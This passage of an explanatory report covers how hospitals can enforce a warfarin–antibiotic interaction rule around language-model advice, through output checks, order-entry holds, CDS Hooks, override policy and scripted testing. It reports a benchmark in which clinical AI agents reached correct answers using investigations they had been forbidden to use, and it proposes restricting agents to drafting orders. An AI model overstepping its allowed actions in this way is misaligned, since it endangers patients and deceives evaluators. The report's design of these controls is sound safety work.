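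They also report that the models' ranking by repair success matched their ranking by violation rate without a handoff, but their tables don't fully support this. Llama 3.1 8B repaired 21 of 22 faulty synthetic answers, yet its violation rate without the handoff was 34.5%. Meditron 7B repaired only 21 of 48, and its rate was 13.0%. Llama's rate was higher because the software blocked 69 of its 200 answers outright, and those answers never reached the repair step. A hospital comparing models needs to know how many faulty answers reach that step.

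The extra prompts most helped Qwen, the weakest model, raising the share of its synthetic answers that the software allowed from 21.5% to 51.5%. Sonnet's share fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.5%. Wu and colleagues recommend the prompts as the standard set-up, but a hospital with a strong model may do as well without them.

The Llama 70B test was the largest, with 2,935 scenarios from 645 patient encounters at Emory University Hospital, Grady Memorial Hospital and University of Colorado Hospital. With the handoff on, no violations got through. This was still true when the researchers deleted important data or added text in which a clinician overrode the safety advice. Each encounter produced four or five scenarios, so the test provides less evidence than 2,935 separate encounters would. The smaller Llama 8B also had no violations with the handoff on, but the software allowed only about 36%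 of its answers.

### A physician's review of the allowed answers

A violation rate of 0.0% didn't mean the answers were safe. One board-certified emergency physician reviewed 50 of the Llama 70B cases from the version with repair but no extra prompts, which also had a 0.0% violation rate. The physician saw the patient's details, the question and the final output, but not the software's decision. The software had allowed 30 answers and withheld 20.

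The physician judged 5 of the 30 allowed answers potentially harmful, and rated two of those as catastrophic. All five had passed the checks but contained errors in clinical reasoning, including a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an inappropriate drug recommendation.

With only 30 allowed answers in the sample, the true share of harmful ones could plausibly be from 7% to 34%. If the sample was representative, even 7% would be about 200 of the roughly 2,900 answers that the software allowed. A second physician might have judged some cases differently, and Wu and colleagues call the review exploratory. But the main finding, that an answer can satisfy every rule and still endanger a patient, holds if the physician was right about even one of the catastrophic answers.

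For the 20 withheld answers, the physician saw only the replacement message, and judged that none was harmful but all lacked critical information. We therefore don't know how many of the original answers were dangerous and how many were good advice with a faulty card. The message is also of little use to a doctor, who is the healthcare provider it refers to. It should at least state which check failed.

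### Rules on form and rules on medical content

The Duke rules mostly concern form and authority. They check whether the card is valid, whether this type of answer may go to this reader, and whether the model acted despite a gap it had reported. A rule on medical content checks whether the advice suits the patient, for example whether a drug is safe to take with their other medicines.

Wu and colleagues report that a model's violation rate can rise while its clinical reasoning remains intact. They trained Llama 8B further on 1,920 example cards. Without checks, its violation rate then rose by 13 to 38 percentage points on three benchmarks, mainly because it had become worse at producing valid cards. After they added 400 examples that taught the format, the violation rates fell below their original levels.

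With checks, the same model had a violation rate of 0.0% on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 conversations written by physicians. Its answers still scored very low for quality, between 0.02 and 0.07.

The answer that recommended trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to the woman on warfarin would pass all 15 rules. Suppose the card declares a treatment recommendation with high confidence, no missing information and no risk flags. The card is valid, so it passes the schema gate. It passes the authority gate because the reader is a doctor and the text matches the declared type. The completeness gate finds nothing wrong because the model overlooked the warfarin without flagging the omission. The tool gate passes the answer because the identifier is hers and the laboratory result counts as a verified source. The metamorphic gate has no second version of her case to compare.

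The rules could stop this answer by luck. If the model's output indicated that it had no current drug list, the completeness gate would reject a treatment recommendation. If the answer were going directly to the patient, the authority gate would reject it, as it would any treatment recommendation sent there, good or bad.

### Adding an interaction lookup

To catch the warfarin case reliably, the output check has to find the drug in the answer, convert its name to a code, and run the hospital's coded rule with that code and the patient's own drug list. In pseudocode, the added step looks like this:

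```
drugs = drugs recommended on the card + drugs recommended in the text

FOR EACH drug:
  code = the drug's code in the hospital's catalogue
  no code found                      ->  ESCALATE
  run the warfarin rule with code and the patient's drug list
    rule allows the drug             ->  go to the next drug
    patient takes warfarin           ->  REPAIR, naming the rule
    unknown if she takes warfarin    ->  ESCALATE with that question

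STILL FAILING after two repairs      ->  ESCALATE
CHECK OR CATALOGUE UNAVAILABLE       ->  ESCALATE
```

Identifying which drug the model recommends is the hardest step. "Avoid Bactrim because she takes warfarin" is good advice, but a check that only searches for "Bactrim" would block it. The card could have one field for drugs the model recommends and another for drugs it advises against. The software would then search the text for every drug name and send the answer back if a name was missing from both fields. This still wouldn't catch an answer that lists Bactrim as a drug to avoid and then recommends it in the text.

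Converting the name to a code is easier. RxNorm, a resource from the US National Library of Medicine, links drug names to standard codes, so the software can apply the same rule to "Bactrim" and "TMP-SMX". If a name has no code, the software can't check the drug against the rules, so the pseudocode passes the case to a clinician.

A repair is useful only if the model has enough information to improve its answer. If nobody knows whether the woman takes warfarin, asking the model to rewrite the draft could lead it to guess, so the pseudocode escalates with that question instead. The last line makes the check fail closed, so the answer stays withheld when the check can't run.

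*MedRule-KG* (2025) describes a small content check of this kind. It stores facts about pairs of drugs, such as whether one drug inhibits an enzyme that breaks down the other. The model classifies each pair as safe or unsafe, and a program checks that answer against three coded rules. If the answer breaks a rule, the program replaces it with "unsafe" when either of two danger rules applies, and with "safe" otherwise.

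This works well when the stored facts are complete, but a missing fact could make a dangerous pair come out as "safe". If the rules can determine the verdict by themselves, the model is needed only to explain it, as in MedDEx.

### Automatic corrections and banned phrases

*CLIN-LLM* (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks medical content and can correct the answer itself. The system predicts a disease from symptoms and vital signs, running the prediction several times with random parts of the network switched off. If the results vary too much, as they did in 18% of cases, it flags the case for an expert and doesn't suggest a treatment. In the other cases, a language model suggests a treatment, and software checks it against antibiotic guidelines and then for drug interactions using RxNorm.

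Hasan and colleagues report that their system made 67% fewer unsafe antibiotic suggestions than GPT-5. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the checks on the written answer contributed. The cases also came from 1,200 records spread evenly over 24 diseases, which is very different from the mix of patients in a hospital.

The published algorithm has two weaknesses that matter for the warfarin rule. First, its input includes symptoms and vital signs but no list of the drugs the patient already takes. The interaction check could find two drugs in the suggested treatment that interact, but it would miss the woman's warfarin unless someone had typed it among her symptoms. Second, after the software fixes an interaction, it returns the answer without repeating the antibiotic check, so the fix could introduce a drug that the guidelines forbid.

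If software corrects a treatment recommendation, the corrected answer should include what changed and why. Zitu and colleagues advise against changing medicines automatically and recommend always sending interaction alerts to a clinician. If an output check replaced trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with another antibiotic without explanation, the doctor wouldn't learn that warfarin was the reason, and might order the original drug if the replacement caused a rash.

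*Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler checks in a wound-care system. One program looks for keywords, such as "necrotizing" (critical risk) and "pus" (high risk), and assigns the highest risk level that any of them triggers. A second program searches the answer for banned phrases, such as unauthorised dosage instructions, and replaces an unsafe answer with a safety alert.

Keyword checks are quick to write and easy to inspect, but unless the program also recognises negation, "no pus" will trigger the same risk level as "pus". A list of banned phrases also can't express the warfarin rule, because "one tablet twice a day" is suitable for many patients but dangerous for this one. Quadri and colleagues validated the system on representative workflows to confirm that each component worked, but this doesn't establish how many unsafe answers the filter would catch in practice.

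### A second model as the checker

A hospital could instead use another model to check the draft for broken rules. This avoids turning prose into fields, and a model can recognise a problem that nobody wrote a keyword for. But Dong and colleagues point out that a model-based filter such as Meta's Llama Guard has no guaranteed reliability, because its output depends on how well the model understands the categories of unsafe content.

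In the Duke study, a learned "critic" that predicted which answers were unsafe added nothing to the fixed rules and repair prompts. It scored 0.632 at telling safe answers from unsafe ones, below the researchers' target of 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this critic was a simple statistical classifier, so its failure is weak evidence about how a strong language model would do the same job.

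*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* compares two ways of checking mental-health chatbot replies against four safety rules. In the first, Llama 3.3 70B read the rules and judged each reply. In the second, the same model answered 15 factual questions about the conversation, a text search answered one more, and a program applied the rules to the answers. The two methods reached the same final verdict in only 104 of 294 conversations.

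| Result | Rules applied by a program | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a crisis contact that the reply already contained | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| False alarms on the crisis-contact rule | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Missed violations of the crisis-contact rule | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Blocked replies in a sample of benign conversations | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

In the first row, the model misapplied the rule even though it could identify crisis contacts. When the researchers asked it directly whether those 55 replies contained one, it correctly said yes for 54. The program's zero in that row comes from its text search for the US numbers 988 and 911, and the judge didn't receive the result of that search.

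The judge did better on the two measures of false alarms. The program treated every unknown fact as the most dangerous possibility, so it intervened often. On 500 further prompts that most of a panel of safety models had rated harmless, it left 56 replies unchanged, added a referral to 364 and blocked 80. Sending every conversation with an unknown fact to a human reviewer would have required 431 reviews.

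An earlier version of the program blocked only 30 of those 500 replies. The increase came mainly from rewording the questions put to the model, and little of it came from changes to the rules. An output check can therefore behave very differently even when its rules have barely changed. This is less of a problem for the warfarin rule if the software reads her medicines from a structured list.

A second model is most useful for catching risks that don't appear in structured data. In *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, a model-based checker found most of the special-population risks that the rule-based program had missed. Across all categories, about 79% of the checker's warnings were correct, and it found about 95% of the real risks. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a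 crossover study in which model screening combined with a physician's review found more medication errors than either did alone.

These results support using a second model to raise extra warnings for a clinician. The second model shouldn't be able to release an answer that a coded rule has withheld, because the warfarin rule would then depend on a model's judgement again.

### Output checks at Amazon Pharmacy

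Rule-based output checks have also run in a working pharmacy. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, which Amazon Pharmacy tested in its production system. MEDIC turns a prescriber's instructions into clear directions for the patient, such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily", but doesn't choose treatments. A technician can accept or edit the suggested directions, and a pharmacist then checks the prescription.

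A small language model extracts the parts of the instruction, including the verb, dose, route and frequency. Software fills in some missing parts from a drug catalogue and assembles the sentence. It withholds the suggestion if any of five rules applies:

1. An extracted part conflicts with the catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet.
2. The model has extracted more than one value for the same part.
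3. There is a dose but no verb, for a drug that needs one.
4. There is no frequency.
5. There is no dose, and the drug is a tablet or capsule.

These rules withheld roughly 20% of suggestions, a figure the company rounded for confidentiality. The catalogue combines RxNorm, daily updates from the US Food and Drug Administration, and Amazon's own data, and covers about 99% of the pharmacy's medicines.

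Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with a larger model trained on 1.5 million past directions, without such rules. On 1,200 prescriptions, the larger model's suggestions would have caused 1.51 times as many near misses as MEDIC's. Near misses are errors that staff catch before they reach the patient. But on the prescriptions where MEDIC made a suggestion, the larger model would have caused only 0.58 times as many near misses as MEDIC. MEDIC did better overall because it withheld suggestions in difficult cases, where the larger model produced confident mistakes.

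In the production test, near misses involving directions fell by 33% compared with the pharmacy's previous software. The test compared periods before and after the change, so other changes at the pharmacy may have contributed. It also measured the whole system, not the five rules alone. Still, the result comes from real prescriptions, unlike those for the other output checks described here.

MEDIC's rules check a direction against facts about the drug, but not against the patient's other medicines. For the woman on warfarin, MEDIC could correctly write "take one tablet by mouth twice daily" for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The pharmacist who checks the prescription afterwards would have to notice the interaction.

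## Enforcing the rule when an order is placed

An order-entry check works the same way wherever the order came from. The order for the woman on warfarin contains the same drug code whether the doctor took the antibiotic from the model's answer or prescribed it out of habit. This makes order entry the strongest place to enforce a rule. Checks on the model's text miss the doctors' own antibiotic choices, which broke the rules more often than the model's did in the Bucharest comparison.

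### From the model's answer to the pharmacy

Suppose the output check missed the interaction, and the doctor accepts the recommendation of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. In a hospital that enforces the warfarin rule at order entry, the following happens:

1. The doctor picks the drug from the order menu, or clicks a button next to the model's answer. The record system creates a draft order with a catalogue code, dose, route and duration.
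2. The doctor presses "sign". Before accepting the signature, the system runs the coded rule on the draft order and the woman's drug list.
3. The list includes warfarin and no pharmacist has approved the combination, so the system holds the order. The doctor sees the reason and can choose another antibiotic.
4. If the doctor still wants this one, the request goes to a pharmacist, who looks at the laboratory report and the latest INR. The pharmacist approves or refuses the combination in a field that only pharmacists can fill in.
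5. If the pharmacist approves, the doctor can sign, and the pharmacy receives the order.

The check has to run before the doctor's signature takes effect. Otherwise staff would have to stop an order that the pharmacy may already be filling. The hospital can also run the check earlier, when the doctor selects the drug, so that the doctor doesn't complete an order that the system will hold. But the check still has to run again at signing, because another doctor may have started the patient on warfarin in the meantime.

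If an order bypasses the first check, the pharmacy's software can still catch the interaction, provided it has the same drug list. Pharmacy record systems have their own alerts for clinical hazards, as Ojeleye, Avery and colleagues explain in *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* (2013).

### Routes around the check

The check applies only to coded orders in the system where it runs. Clinicians can get a drug to a patient by other routes, often for good reasons, and the hospital has to deal with each of these routes.

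| Route | How the drug bypasses the rule | How the hospital can close the route |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal order | A doctor tells a nurse to give the drug, and the nurse takes it from ward stock | The nurse enters the order first, and the drug cabinet opens only for a checked order |
| Free-text order | A doctor types "Bactrim, 3 days" in a comment, so the order has no drug code | The pharmacy doesn't dispense from comments, and a pharmacist re-enters the drug as a coded order |
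| Second system | Intensive care or the cancer clinic orders drugs in separate software | Both systems share one drug list, and the pharmacy runs the rule on orders from both |
| Outside pharmacy | A doctor phones in a prescription | Hospital policy requires electronic prescriptions, and staff record any exceptions |

The second system is the easiest route to overlook, because the people using it aren't trying to avoid the rule. If the cancer clinic's software keeps its own drug list, the warfarin rule can run correctly in both systems and still miss the combination when warfarin is on one list and the antibiotic is on the other.

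Emergencies need an exception to the first row. A nurse can't type an order while helping to resuscitate a patient, so the hospital should let staff give the drug first and enter the order afterwards. The rule then runs after the drug is given, but it can still prompt someone to stop the next dose.

A check that gets in the way also encourages people to avoid it. *Exploring Workarounds Related to Electronic Health Record System Usage* lists the continued use of paper among the unwanted consequences of workarounds. Among the welcome ones, it includes ordering the wrong drug on purpose so that the alert will suggest the right one. A hospital's count of the orders its rules have stopped may therefore include some that nobody meant to place.

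### What CDS Hooks sends and returns

Many hospitals run rules on a separate server or buy them from another company. The record system must then send the order out for checking and act on the reply. HL7's *CDS Hooks* is a standard for this exchange. Its current version, 2.0.1, is for trial use, and version 3.0 is out for ballot.

The record system can call a service at certain moments, called hooks, and the important one for the warfarin rule is order-sign. According to HL7's *Order Sign*, this hook fires when a clinician is ready to sign an order, which is one of the last events before the order stops being a draft. It can also fire when a clinician re-signs a revised order, so it can cover changes as well as new prescriptions.

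The request identifies the clinician and the patient, and contains the unsigned orders from the current session with their doses and routes. The woman started warfarin long ago, so it isn't among these orders, and the service also needs her drug list. The record system can run a search that the service specifies and attach the result to the request, which the standard calls prefetch, or it can give the service a temporary access token to fetch the list itself.

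The coded rule has to distinguish a search that finds nothing from a search that fails, as prefetch does. In prefetch, the record system returns an empty result if a search finds nothing. If the search fails, for example because of a connection problem, it leaves the result out or attaches an error report. A failed search should make the warfarin condition "unknown", and so should an empty result if staff haven't confirmed the list. A service that can't get the data it needs must return error 412 instead of an answer.

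The service can read only the records that the signing clinician is allowed to see. If a hospital hides some clinics' records from other staff, the rule cannot account for drugs listed in those records.

The service replies with "cards", which are short messages for the clinician. For the woman on warfarin, the reply could be:

```
{
  "cards": [
    {
      "summary": "Patient takes warfarin. A pharmacist must approve this antibiotic.",
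      "indicator": "critical",
      "source": { "label": "Hospital warfarin rule, version 1.0" }
    }
  ]
}
```

This card doesn't block the order, because no field on it makes the record system refuse the signature. Under the standard, the record system may display the card, and the clinician can follow its advice, ignore it or dismiss it, with or without a reason. The card's indicator can be "info", "warning" or "critical", and the record system may use it to choose a colour or a sorting order. The highest level, "critical", was called "hard-stop" until version 1.0, according to HL7's *Change Log*.

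A service can also return system actions, which are proposed changes to the record that can take effect without the clinician doing anything. For example, a service could propose deleting a draft order, but the record system determines whether to apply the change.

A returned warning therefore becomes binding only if the hospital configures its record system to hold the order. A product can fully support CDS Hooks and still only show a message that the doctor can close. Before buying, a hospital should ask the supplier to demonstrate that a critical card stops a doctor from signing an order for a test patient, and then to show what releases the order.

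HL7's *Da Vinci*, a guide to using hooks for insurance coverage, says that some record systems won't support every hook or every type of order. The hospital should test tablet orders, infusion orders, renewals and discharge prescriptions separately, because a system could call the service for some and not others.

### When the check can't run

HL7 says that services should respond within about half a second. If the reply is late or never comes, the record system has to do something with the order. In *Issue #14 How should a cds-service let an EHR know* (2017), a discussion among people working on the standard, one participant argued that record systems should handle planned downtime, with the service's supplier warning hospitals well in advance. The group later agreed not to prescribe a format for error messages, and to stress in the documentation that record systems should log failed calls.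 A hospital should therefore set its own time limit and decide what happens to the order when a service misses it.

When a check can't run, the system can either hold the order (failing closed) or let it through (failing open). The right choice depends on the rule.

If the warfarin check can't run, the system should hold the antibiotic order for the woman with the urinary infection, for the same reason it holds the order when her drug list is unconfirmed. The doctor can phone a pharmacist or choose an antibiotic that doesn't need the check.

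A hospital may require doctors to document a reason for ordering a carbapenem. If the server running that rule goes down just before a doctor orders one for a man in septic shock, the rule should fail open, letting the order through without the check. Waiting could kill him, whereas a few hours on an unnecessarily broad antibiotic would do much less harm, and the team can change the drug the next morning.

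The hospital has to choose the setting for each rule, because a single setting for the whole connection would be wrong for one of these patients. It should also run the missed checks when the service returns. A late check still helps with the warfarin rule on a ward, because someone can stop the antibiotic the next day, but it is too late for a penicillin allergy, since a severe reaction can begin within minutes of the first dose.

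Long outages are harder because a pharmacist can handle a few phone calls, but not every antibiotic order in the hospital for eight hours. One solution is to keep a copy of the few most important rules inside the record system, so they don't depend on an outside server.

### Models that enter orders themselves

So far, a person has placed the order. Developers are now building agents, models that use software tools to look up information and make changes. In a hospital, an agent could read a patient's record and order tests and drugs directly. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, quotes a researcher who calls this "a much higher bar for autonomy". The Stanford team tested about a dozen models on 300 physician-written tasks in a virtual record system with 100 patient profiles.

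An agent can act only through its tools, so limiting them limits the damage it can do. *KlinikeBench* (2026), a test environment with 333 clinical tasks, has 140 different tool names, but each task makes only about 11 available on average, and the software rejects calls to any others. A hospital could similarly give its agent one tool for reading the drug list and another for creating a draft order. It should not give the agent a tool for signing orders, approving drug combinations or editing rules. Then, even if a doctor persuaded the agent to try to sign an order, the record system would not accept its signature.

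An agent can reach a correct answer without staying within its limits. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 real patient cases. Up to one in five correct verdicts relied on an investigation that the case authors had explicitly prohibited. A test that scored only the final answer would have counted these as successes. Every system also committed to an answer more often than the evidence justified.

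With draft-only access, the agent prepares an order and a clinician signs it, which triggers the order-sign check. The agent should have its own account. If it uses the clinician's login, the record system can't distinguish the agent's actions from the clinician's, so it can't enforce the ban on signing.

Limiting the agent to drafts also reduces the harm when a tool fails. Suppose the agent sends an order, gets no confirmation, and sends it again. The woman may get a double dose if the agent can place orders itself, but if it can only create drafts, the doctor sees two and deletes one.

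In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) introduced six kinds of tool failure into clinical tasks and tested nine model configurations. On tasks that a configuration could complete when the tools worked, it failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with a fault. The team then added MedGuard, software in the tool layer that verifies what the agent has read and, when the outcome of an attempt to write to the record is unclear, determines what happened. MedGuard raised the rate of safe success by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. The researchers caused the faults deliberately, so the failure rates don't predict how often an agent would fail on a ward.

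### Orders for the wrong patient

A draft gives less protection when the agent has the wrong patient. The order may look reasonable, and a busy doctor may sign it without noticing whose record it is in.

*Clinical Agents Don't Care*, by Klang and colleagues, is a study of six models and 1.2 million tool calls. According to Wu and colleagues, the models often missed identity errors. Klang's team built a record environment from real emergency department data. Each agent had to copy diagnosis codes from the headers of ten visit records into the patient's record, and could enter "UNKNOWN" if unsure. In the clean version, all ten records belonged to the same patient. In the others, the team altered one record by replacing its header with another patient's, changing one digit of the medical record number, or shifting the patient's age.

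Copying codes is simpler than prescribing, and the study doesn't show how often agents would order drugs for the wrong patient. Even so, a model is a poor choice for this check, since ordinary software can compare two record numbers digit by digit without missing a difference. That comparison would not catch the shifted age, because the record number still matches, so the software also has to compare a second identifier, such as the date of birth.

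The record system can enforce this when the agent requests access. CDS Hooks allows an access token that works for only one patient, and a hospital could issue the same kind of token to its agent. A request about any other patient would then fail before anything changed, which the Duke output check can't ensure. The doctor could still open the wrong record. Every identifier would then match, so the signing screen should show the patient's name, age and photograph next to the drug.

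### Soft alerts and hard stops

Warning the doctor instead of holding the order can avoid delaying treatment, but clinicians dismiss most warnings. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites an older finding that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. That finding is too old, and its range too wide, to predict the rate in a particular hospital today.

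One cause of overrides is alert fatigue. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes how clinicians who face too many alerts become less responsive to all of them, including the important ones. Another cause is that many alerts aren't relevant to the patient, so dismissing them is the right decision. A hospital can't tell from a high override rate which cause is responsible, so it has to read a sample of the dismissed alerts.

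Soft alerts still do some good. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* reports that drug alerts have been associated with a 22% decrease in prescription errors. But *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) notes that earlier studies of software for preventing drug interactions found only modest results, because clinicians responded to few of the alerts.

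Brian Strom's group also tested a stronger measure, a nearly hard stop on prescribing warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together. In a trial that ran from August 2006 to February 2007, they randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia to either the stop or standard practice. AHRQ's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary from the US government's healthcare research agency, says that the stop essentially prevented clinicians from prescribing the two drugs together.

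| | Nearly hard stop | Standard practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The stop worked about four times as often as standard practice and interrupted few people. Penn Medicine counted 8,826 prescriptions for either drug during the trial, and fewer than 4% set off an alert. That is about two alerts a day across both hospitals, so holding orders for this one combination wouldn't overwhelm the pharmacists. The burden grows when a hospital holds orders for hundreds of combinations.

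The university's review board ended the trial early because the stop had delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately. Two needed the antibiotic and two needed warfarin. Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the stop "actually hurt people".

Despite the stop, clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes after 83 of the 194 alerts. Under standard practice, they would have dropped the order after about 26 of the alerts, so the stop prevented roughly 85 additional reorders. However, the trial counted an alert as a success even if the clinician reordered the drug after eleven minutes. Whether the benefit was worth four delays depends on how many of those patients would have bled, and the trial didn't measure bleeding.

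The trial took place long before doctors had language models, so it doesn't show how they respond to a stop just after reading a persuasive recommendation for the drug. They might be more determined to get the order through, or more willing to give it up if the model immediately suggests a suitable alternative.

### Clinicians reviewing the model's advice

A hold passes the decision to a person, who may also trust the model too much. People tend to accept a computer's advice and disregard information that contradicts it, which is called automation bias. If the pharmacist reads the model's fluent argument for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole before looking at the drug list, the review may add little protection.

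*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of this problem with ChatGPT-4o, an older model. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compares AI-trained physicians who made diagnoses with error-free advice and those whose advice contained errors. Both groups could choose whether to use the advice. Because both had access to the model, a difference in their scores would show the effect of wrong advice, separately from the effect of having AI.

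An earlier radiology experiment shows how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. A system that the radiologists believed to be AI suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

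| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the system's suggestion was wrong. The system was simulated and produced no written argument, so these figures can't be applied directly to a pharmacist reading a model's answer. The review notes a plausible concern that fluent text makes the bias worse, but the studies it found had not tested this directly.

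The approval screen can reduce the risk by showing the pharmacist the facts before the advice. It should start with the rule, the warfarin entry on the drug list, the latest INR and the laboratory's list of antibiotics that would work, and it can put the model's explanation behind a link. The hospital should also prevent the doctor who accepted the recommendation from approving the exception, because that doctor has already been persuaded.

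### Who may override a rule

A hospital writing an override policy can start by asking whether any patient could benefit from breaking the rule. If none could, the rule doesn't need an override. If some could, the strength of the override should depend on how serious the harm is and how dangerous it would be to wait for a second person.

| Type of rule | Example | Who can release the order |
|---|---|---|
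| No override | The patient identifiers don't match | Nobody. The clinician cancels the order and starts again in the right record |
| Second signature | Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | A pharmacist |
| Reason required | A broad-spectrum antibiotic without a documented reason | The ordering doctor, after giving a reason |
| Notice only | An interaction that needs only routine monitoring | No release needed |

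Hospitals should make very few rules impossible to override. One candidate is the ban on injecting vincristine, a cancer drug, into the spinal fluid, because doing so is nearly always fatal. Most rules that seem absolute have exceptions. For example, specialists sometimes give a drug to an allergic patient in gradually increasing doses when nothing else will work, so a hospital should let clinicians override an allergy rule with a second signature.

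The second-signature rule needs an exception for emergencies. If a patient on warfarin has a life-threatening infection that only this antibiotic will treat, the doctor should be able to release the order alone by stating that it is an emergency, and a pharmacist should review it afterwards. For ordinary requests, the hospital should set a deadline for a pharmacist to answer. If nobody answers by then, the request should go to a named senior pharmacist, because an unread request can cause the same kind of delay that ended the Philadelphia trial.

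Requiring a reason is the weakest of these controls. Under CDS Hooks, a service can list reasons for the clinician to choose from when dismissing a card. If one of them is "benefit outweighs risk", a hurried doctor can select it every time. Reasons that someone can check later, such as "resistant to all other antibiotics tested", are more useful. "A pharmacist has approved this" should never be on the list, because the record system can check for the approval directly.

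The model should have no authority to override any rule. The rules exist partly to catch the model's mistakes, so letting it release its own orders would mean letting it check its own work. If a doctor can persuade the model to drop a warning, the doctor could also persuade it to override a rule.

The model can also help by finding the culture result and the last three INR values, listing the alternatives and drafting the request to the pharmacist. It shouldn't write the doctor's reason for an override, because a fluent reason that the doctor hasn't thought about is worse than a short one that the doctor typed. The pharmacist would also be rereading the model's argument under the doctor's name.

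### Patients the rule doesn't fit

Doctors often object that rigid rules harm unusual patients, because the people who write a rule may not have foreseen the patient a doctor is treating. The four patients in Philadelphia whose treatment was delayed are good evidence for this objection, because the stop worked as intended and they still went without a drug they needed.

Soft alerts also harm patients, though less visibly. If a doctor dismisses a warning and the patient bleeds nine days later, few people will connect the two, whereas staff will notice the same afternoon if a hard stop delays an antibiotic. Comparing only the harms that staff notice therefore makes hard stops look worse than they are.

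The better answer is to handle exceptions quickly. A binding rule must be able to hold an order, but the hold can be short. If a pharmacist responds within ten minutes and the doctor can release the order in an emergency, an unusual patient loses little time. This works less well in a small hospital with no pharmacist at night, which would have to arrange remote cover or let a second doctor approve the combination. If it can do neither, it should use a soft alert.

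If pharmacists quickly approve almost every exception request, doctors will learn to treat the hold as a formality, and pharmacists may stop reading the requests carefully. The hospital can review the approvals to find exceptions that should be written into the rule. If most are for patients with HIV who need the antibiotic, the hospital can exempt those patients on the condition that their INR is monitored more closely, and keep the hold for everyone else.

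## Testing and recording whether the rule held

When a rule fails to run, the doctor sees no sign of it. For example, if a rule should hold trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole orders for patients on warfarin but doesn't run, the doctor signs the order and sees the same screen as for a patient who has never taken warfarin. To find such failures, the hospital has to test the rule before use, count its actions once it is in use, and keep records detailed enough to check a single decision.

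### Scripted patients

Testers can start with the kind of invented cases that Gárate and colleagues propose, each with an expected result. Some patients must trigger the rule, while others are near misses who resemble patients at risk but must not trigger a hold. In this set for the warfarin rule, the doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole unless the table shows otherwise.

| Scripted patient | Expected result |
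|---|---|
| Takes warfarin, and the doctor orders the antibiotic once as tablets and once as an infusion | Hold both orders |
| Takes the antibiotic, and the doctor starts warfarin | Hold |
| Took her last warfarin tablet yesterday | Hold |
| Stopped warfarin three months ago, and a nurse confirmed the drug list today | Allow |
| Takes apixaban, a different blood thinner, and has a confirmed drug list | Allow |
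| Takes warfarin, and the doctor orders nitrofurantoin, a different antibiotic | Allow |
| Has an empty drug list that nobody has confirmed | Hold and ask |
| Has a drug list that fails to load | Hold and ask |

Without near misses, which the rule should let through, a faulty rule that held every antibiotic order would pass the test. The near misses also have to be realistic. *ClinGuard* ran five checks on 200 proposals with no planted faults. Three checks never fired and one fired twice, but the check for a missing prerequisite fired on all 200 because every proposal lacked a required document. That check may have been right each time, but the test couldn't show whether it would let a complete proposal through. In another run, the gate for required signatures went untested because none of the proposals needed a signature.

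A hospital that tests only the whole chain can leave its later checks untested. If the rule executor never offers trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and the drug never appears in the model's output, the hold at order entry has nothing to stop, so the test doesn't show whether the hold works. Testers should also run each check with the earlier ones switched off.

Testers need several versions of each patient to check the parts that use a model. They can move the warfarin from the drug list to a clinic letter, call it Coumadin, leave out the INR, or have the doctor object to the warning. They should run each version more than once because the model's answer can vary. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes simulated patients who conceal safety-critical facts and escalate their demands, each with its own scoring checklist. After training on such patients,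 the model still recommended treatments that were unsafe for the patient, at a rate of 0.8%. The researchers consider safety software outside the model a precondition for using the model.

Scripted tests do find faults. *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* describes software that warns about drugs that conflict with a transplant patient's laboratory results. In the first round of testing, which used invented and real patients, the software caught 76% of the conflicts and gave no warning in 96% of the cases without a conflict. The team fixed the bugs and retested until both figures reached 100%. They probably scored the final version on the same patients they had used to find the bugs, so new patients could still reveal more.

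The hospital has to rerun the whole set after any change to the model, the prompt, the drug list, the rule or the record system. A small change can have large effects. Rewording some questions was the main reason the output check for mental-health chatbots began to block more harmless prompts. If the vendor can update the model without notice, the hospital should also run the set on a schedule.

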